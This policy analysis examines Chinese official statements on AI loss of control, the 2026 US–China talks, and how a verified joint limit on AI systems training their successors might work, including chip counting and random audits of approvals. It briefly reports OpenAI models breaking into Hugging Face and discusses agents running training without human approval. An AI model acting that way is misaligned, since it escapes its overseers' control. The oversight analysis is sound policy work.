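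## Chinese leaders' statements and the 2026 talks with the United States

China's top leaders could order every developer in the country to keep AI systems from training their successors. They have often called for human control of AI and for international rules, but they have not offered in any of their main statements to stop any kind of AI research, alone or with the United States.

### What leaders and Party writers have said about control

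MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the most encouraging Chinese statements. It quotes no Chinese leader on recursive self-improvement (RSI). MIRI, an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, would surely have included such a quote if it had found one. The only text in the memo that mentions RSI is TC260's framework, which is just guidance.

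| Date | Text | Who stands behind it | What it contains on control | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign Ministry | Support for a UN-based institution to govern AI | No |
| November 2024 | Understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden | Both presidents | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| July 2025 | Speech by Zheng Nanning | A scientist who had briefed the Politburo | AI in charge of its own training could escape human control | Yes |
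| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The World AI Conference (WAIC) | Shared safety testing and emergency response | No |
| July 2026 | Speech at WAIC | Xi Jinping | AI must always be "under human control" | No |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi* | The Party's theory journal | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival | Probably, depending on the translation |

Xi's speech has the most authority, because officials at every level follow his lead. He called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and listed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the means. A week later a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website repeated the list almost word for word, and within two months TC260 had included it in its framework. If Xi ever said that a person must approve the training of each new model, regulators would probably put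 that in their documents just as quickly.

ECNS's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that Xi asked the world four questions about AI, covering how to live with thinking machines, security when algorithms help to make decisions, ethics, and sharing the benefits. None of them was about who should decide how the next AI system is trained. In the same speech, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", which Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) interprets as a criticism of American controls on chip exports.

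Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo (the Party's 24 most senior officials) in April 2025, came much closer to the subject in a public warning at WAIC three months later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He argued that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

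Nobody outside the meeting knows whether Zheng told the Politburo the same thing. But TC260 used very similar words about RSI fourteen months after his speech, so by then he was at least not alone in his concern.

The 2025 action plan has less authority than its title suggests. Its 13 proposals include mutually recognised safety tests and a system for sharing information about threats. Both would help with a joint limit. Concordia AI points out that the plan came out under the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no government body publicly took responsibility for carrying it out.

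The *Qiushi* article of 16 November contains the most alarming language. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for slowing AI development, and readers could take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

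The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is also ambiguous, as some readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which could simply be rapid progress. "Intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. If the Chinese term refers to Good's idea, the journal was warning about RSI.

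Still, the Party press's treatment of AI risk changed considerably in five months. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a sister magazine of *Qiushi*, that AI is a tool without consciousness and that panic about machines replacing people was a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgment. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) described growing agreement that loss of control was a real risk in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website. Zhong blamed the American preference for letting markets lead, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. By November, *Qiushi* itself had published discussion of human survival. These pieces had different writers, so the sequence doesn't prove that the leadership changed its mind, but it suggests that the subject has become safer to raise.

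Officials have been at least as consistent about growth. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that in January Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and asked for a whole-of-nation effort. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), as quoted by Yang, calls for spreading AI through the economy to bring about a revolutionary leap in productivity. Ten days after the *Qiushi* warning, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, praised AI as a source of growth in *The intelligent economy* (2026).

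Chinese officials don't seem to see a conflict between the two messages. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), published in the Party-run newspaper Global Times, presents the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as part of building a foundation for governance "through strength at home". If releasing a powerful new model counts as progress in governance, it would be hard to present a limit on training the next one as progress as well.

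### Two accounts of each meeting

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the second round was never put on the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office. Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of AI talks in 2026, when they met three times.

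| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | "Constructive exchanges on AI" and an agreement to launch talks between governments | Trump: possible joint "guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November | The same, plus an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" |
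| Shenzhen, November | Xi: the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: people should stay involved in military decisions |

Self-improvement does not appear in either side's account of any of these meetings, going by the official statements and press reports.

In May Bessent described the problem as terrorists and criminals getting hold of powerful models. That is easy for the two governments to discuss, because neither would have to limit its own research. He also said the United States could hold the talks because it was ahead, the same argument Anthropic makes in its policy paper on China.

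The September meeting produced the most practical result, the incident channel. If it works, either government could use it to tell the other about an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. But Trump ruled out any slowdown on the day the two governments announced the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps as much as two, while most evaluators measure four to eight months. Trump treated the lead as a reason not to pause, although a lead of the size he described would give American companies more room to pause safely.

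The November meeting sounded more promising, but what it achieved is less clear. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's words, citing the state news agency. The next day Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* adds that the White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting.

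Bessent's point about military decisions is the most specific outcome from Shenzhen, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. A rule about who orders a strike would not affect a company that lets its models train their successors.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump is also less able to deliver a deal than he was in May, since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The two are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness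 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

In a separate effort, a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 28 September, which the Finnish president's office published. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but did not list the signatories. China's participation is unconfirmed, so the Call should not count as evidence of Chinese restraint.

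### How China answered the American calls to slow down

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked leading developers to slow down and give safety research another year or two. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that he also backed restrictions on chip exports and measures that would slow China enough to widen the American lead. To Beijing this could easily look like a plan for everybody to slow down while the Americans stay ahead.

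The Foreign Ministry's replies reflect that mixture. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on the need to "promptly strengthen safeguards" so that AI does not get out of control. He wanted the United Nations to play the main role, and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. When a reporter asked whether Chinese AI threatened the United States, he complained of "threat narratives" and "malicious competition". The Global Times called Amodei's idea of containing China an "unrealistic delusion". Guo rejected containment but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown for everyone.

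In an essay published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, worried most about deepfakes, foreign influence and threats to Party rule, and then about cyberattacks. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as dangers to China, and called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution". His views matter because his ministry would probably have a say in whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese laboratory.

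Engineers at leading Chinese companies told Mint that catastrophe seemed a distant concern while their models still trailed American ones. Zilan Qian offered the sensible explanation that people at American laboratories may be seeing more dangerous things. If she is right, Chinese engineers could become more worried as their models catch up, though perhaps only after they have automated much of their own research.

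Others in China suspect that the warnings are good for business. 虎嗅网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, argues that only the biggest companies can afford heavy safety audits, so audits would shut out smaller firms and open-source developers. It adds that the same companies would help decide what counts as dangerous, and that because they say dangerous AI calls for stronger defensive AI, every warning gives them a reason to raise more money and buy more chips. The article expresses equal suspicion of Nvidia, which sells the chips and dismisses the warnings, but accepts that the talk of RSI has some basis.

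The argument is a good reason to be wary of a licensing system that OpenAI and Anthropic designed. It is weaker against a limit on successor training, which would most hurt the companies that have automated the most research, and those are probably American. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Chinese sceptics would learn more by seeing whether American companies accepted a limit that bound them first.

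Slowing down can be discussed openly in China, however. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, one of the scientists who signed the Beijing red lines, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". China Daily, which is state-run, added that the views were not necessarily its own, but its editors would hardly have chosen that headline if the authorities had ruled out slowing down.

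### Would Beijing stop if Washington did?

Chinese officials' repeated calls for joint rules are the best evidence for conditional restraint. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss "robust rules" through the UN. Later that year Xi promoted a world AI organisation that could set such rules. Ding's remark comes closest to the reasoning behind conditional restraint, because a country that blames the danger on competition has a reason to want all competitors to stop together.

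Nobody has tested these offers. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. Chinese diplomats can therefore call for strict rules every year with little risk that the United States will agree to them.

The understanding on nuclear weapons is an encouraging precedent for a deal between the two leading AI powers. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, Fortune (2024) reported, China had declined to sign a declaration with much the same content at a Seoul summit of nearly 100 countries. So although China says it prefers the UN, it agreed with the American president on a limit that it would not sign in a larger group.

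But the nuclear understanding did not require either side to give up anything it wanted, because no leader wants to hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine. Neither side had to let the other verify its compliance. A limit on AI systems training their successors would take away something companies in both countries are working hard to get. It would also have to cover decisions that engineers make every week without any president's involvement.

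Chinese leaders have offered to write rules, share tests and build warning systems, but not to stop training any AI system, which is one reason to doubt that China would hold back. The term "human control" is also loose enough that approving an annual budget could count. According to Mint, the people who build and regulate China's leading models do not intend to slow down while America refines its own. A country that is behind in AI also has some reasons to want a joint limit, but Chinese leaders have not publicly argued for one on those grounds.

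China would probably also ask for chips in return, but Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted it to get only "older chips".

On balance, the leaders' statements give no reason to expect China to hold back unilaterally. They leave open whether it would do so conditionally, but only because American leaders haven't offered terms that would force China to answer. Washington would give up little by making a narrow proposal that a person in each country must approve every full-sized training run. We would learn much more from a Chinese refusal than from another speech about human control.

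### What a joint limit would have to say

To turn "joint guardrails" into a limit on successor training, negotiators would first have to define which training runs count. The amount of computation is the easiest measure, but the threshold matters. American negotiators would notice that a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would cover GPT-5, at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate, but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴. The rule would also have to add up later rounds of training on the same model, since Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 from its predecessor with one extra month of training.

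They would then have to agree on which decisive steps need a person's approval. A named person would need to sign before each run began, after reading a summary of what the AI agents had designed. The rule would have to apply to models that companies only use internally, and to runs in rented data centres abroad. Both sides would also want to know how long the limit would last and what would happen if one of them found a violation.

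### How far outsiders could check

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips for a long time. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a run the size of GPT-5's would keep 20,000 chips busy for about 95 days and draw 28 megawatts. Inspectors could find a site like that from its power supply and cooling equipment. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would need only 2,000 of the same chips for 12 weeks and draw less than 3 megawatts, which many ordinary factories also use. As Chinese methods need less computing, inspectors will be able to learn less from satellite pictures and electricity bills.

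Counting chips would help with the smaller sites. In May, according to Fudan University, Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, so the seller would know where as many as 750,000 chips were supposed to go. But Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025. An American inspector would need records from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and from data centres in third countries where Chinese firms rent computers.

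Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the two countries. It might record how much computation a chip had done, and ideally prove it without revealing the model. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. The United States already requires some chips to pass through its territory for testing before they go to China, and Fudan University reports that this has heightened Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. China would be even more suspicious of a monitoring device from an American company. Each side would have to be able to take the other's device apart, or they would have to build one together.

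Even perfect monitoring of chips could show only how many large runs there were, not whether a person had approved them. Inspectors could then compare that count with the signed approvals. If a data centre had done twice as much work as the declared training, experiments and customer traffic could account for, the company would have to explain the difference.

Inspectors would not need to read every record. Suppose a company trains 20 full-sized models in a year and inspectors examine five at random. If agents ran one of the 20 without approval, the inspectors have a 25% chance of picking it. If agents ran four, the chance of picking at least one is about 72%. RSI needs one generation of models after another, so a company seriously pursuing it would have to cheat repeatedly, which would make it easier to catch. Inspectors could also interview the engineer who approved a run to judge whether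 they had reviewed it or just clicked a button.

Getting access for inspectors may be the hardest part. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and Brakel notes that OpenAI's chief executive has also backed on-site inspectors. Letting in evaluators whom a rival government trusts is a much bigger step. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up", and Chen's essay warned of foreign spies using AI to collect China's secrets. Both governments might accept inspectors from a third country who saw the approvals and chip records but not the code or the models.

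As a smaller first step, the two governments could use the incident channel they agreed on in September to notify each other before very large training runs and name the person who approved each one. Neither could verify the notices at first, but each would have a list of runs to check if inspections ever began.
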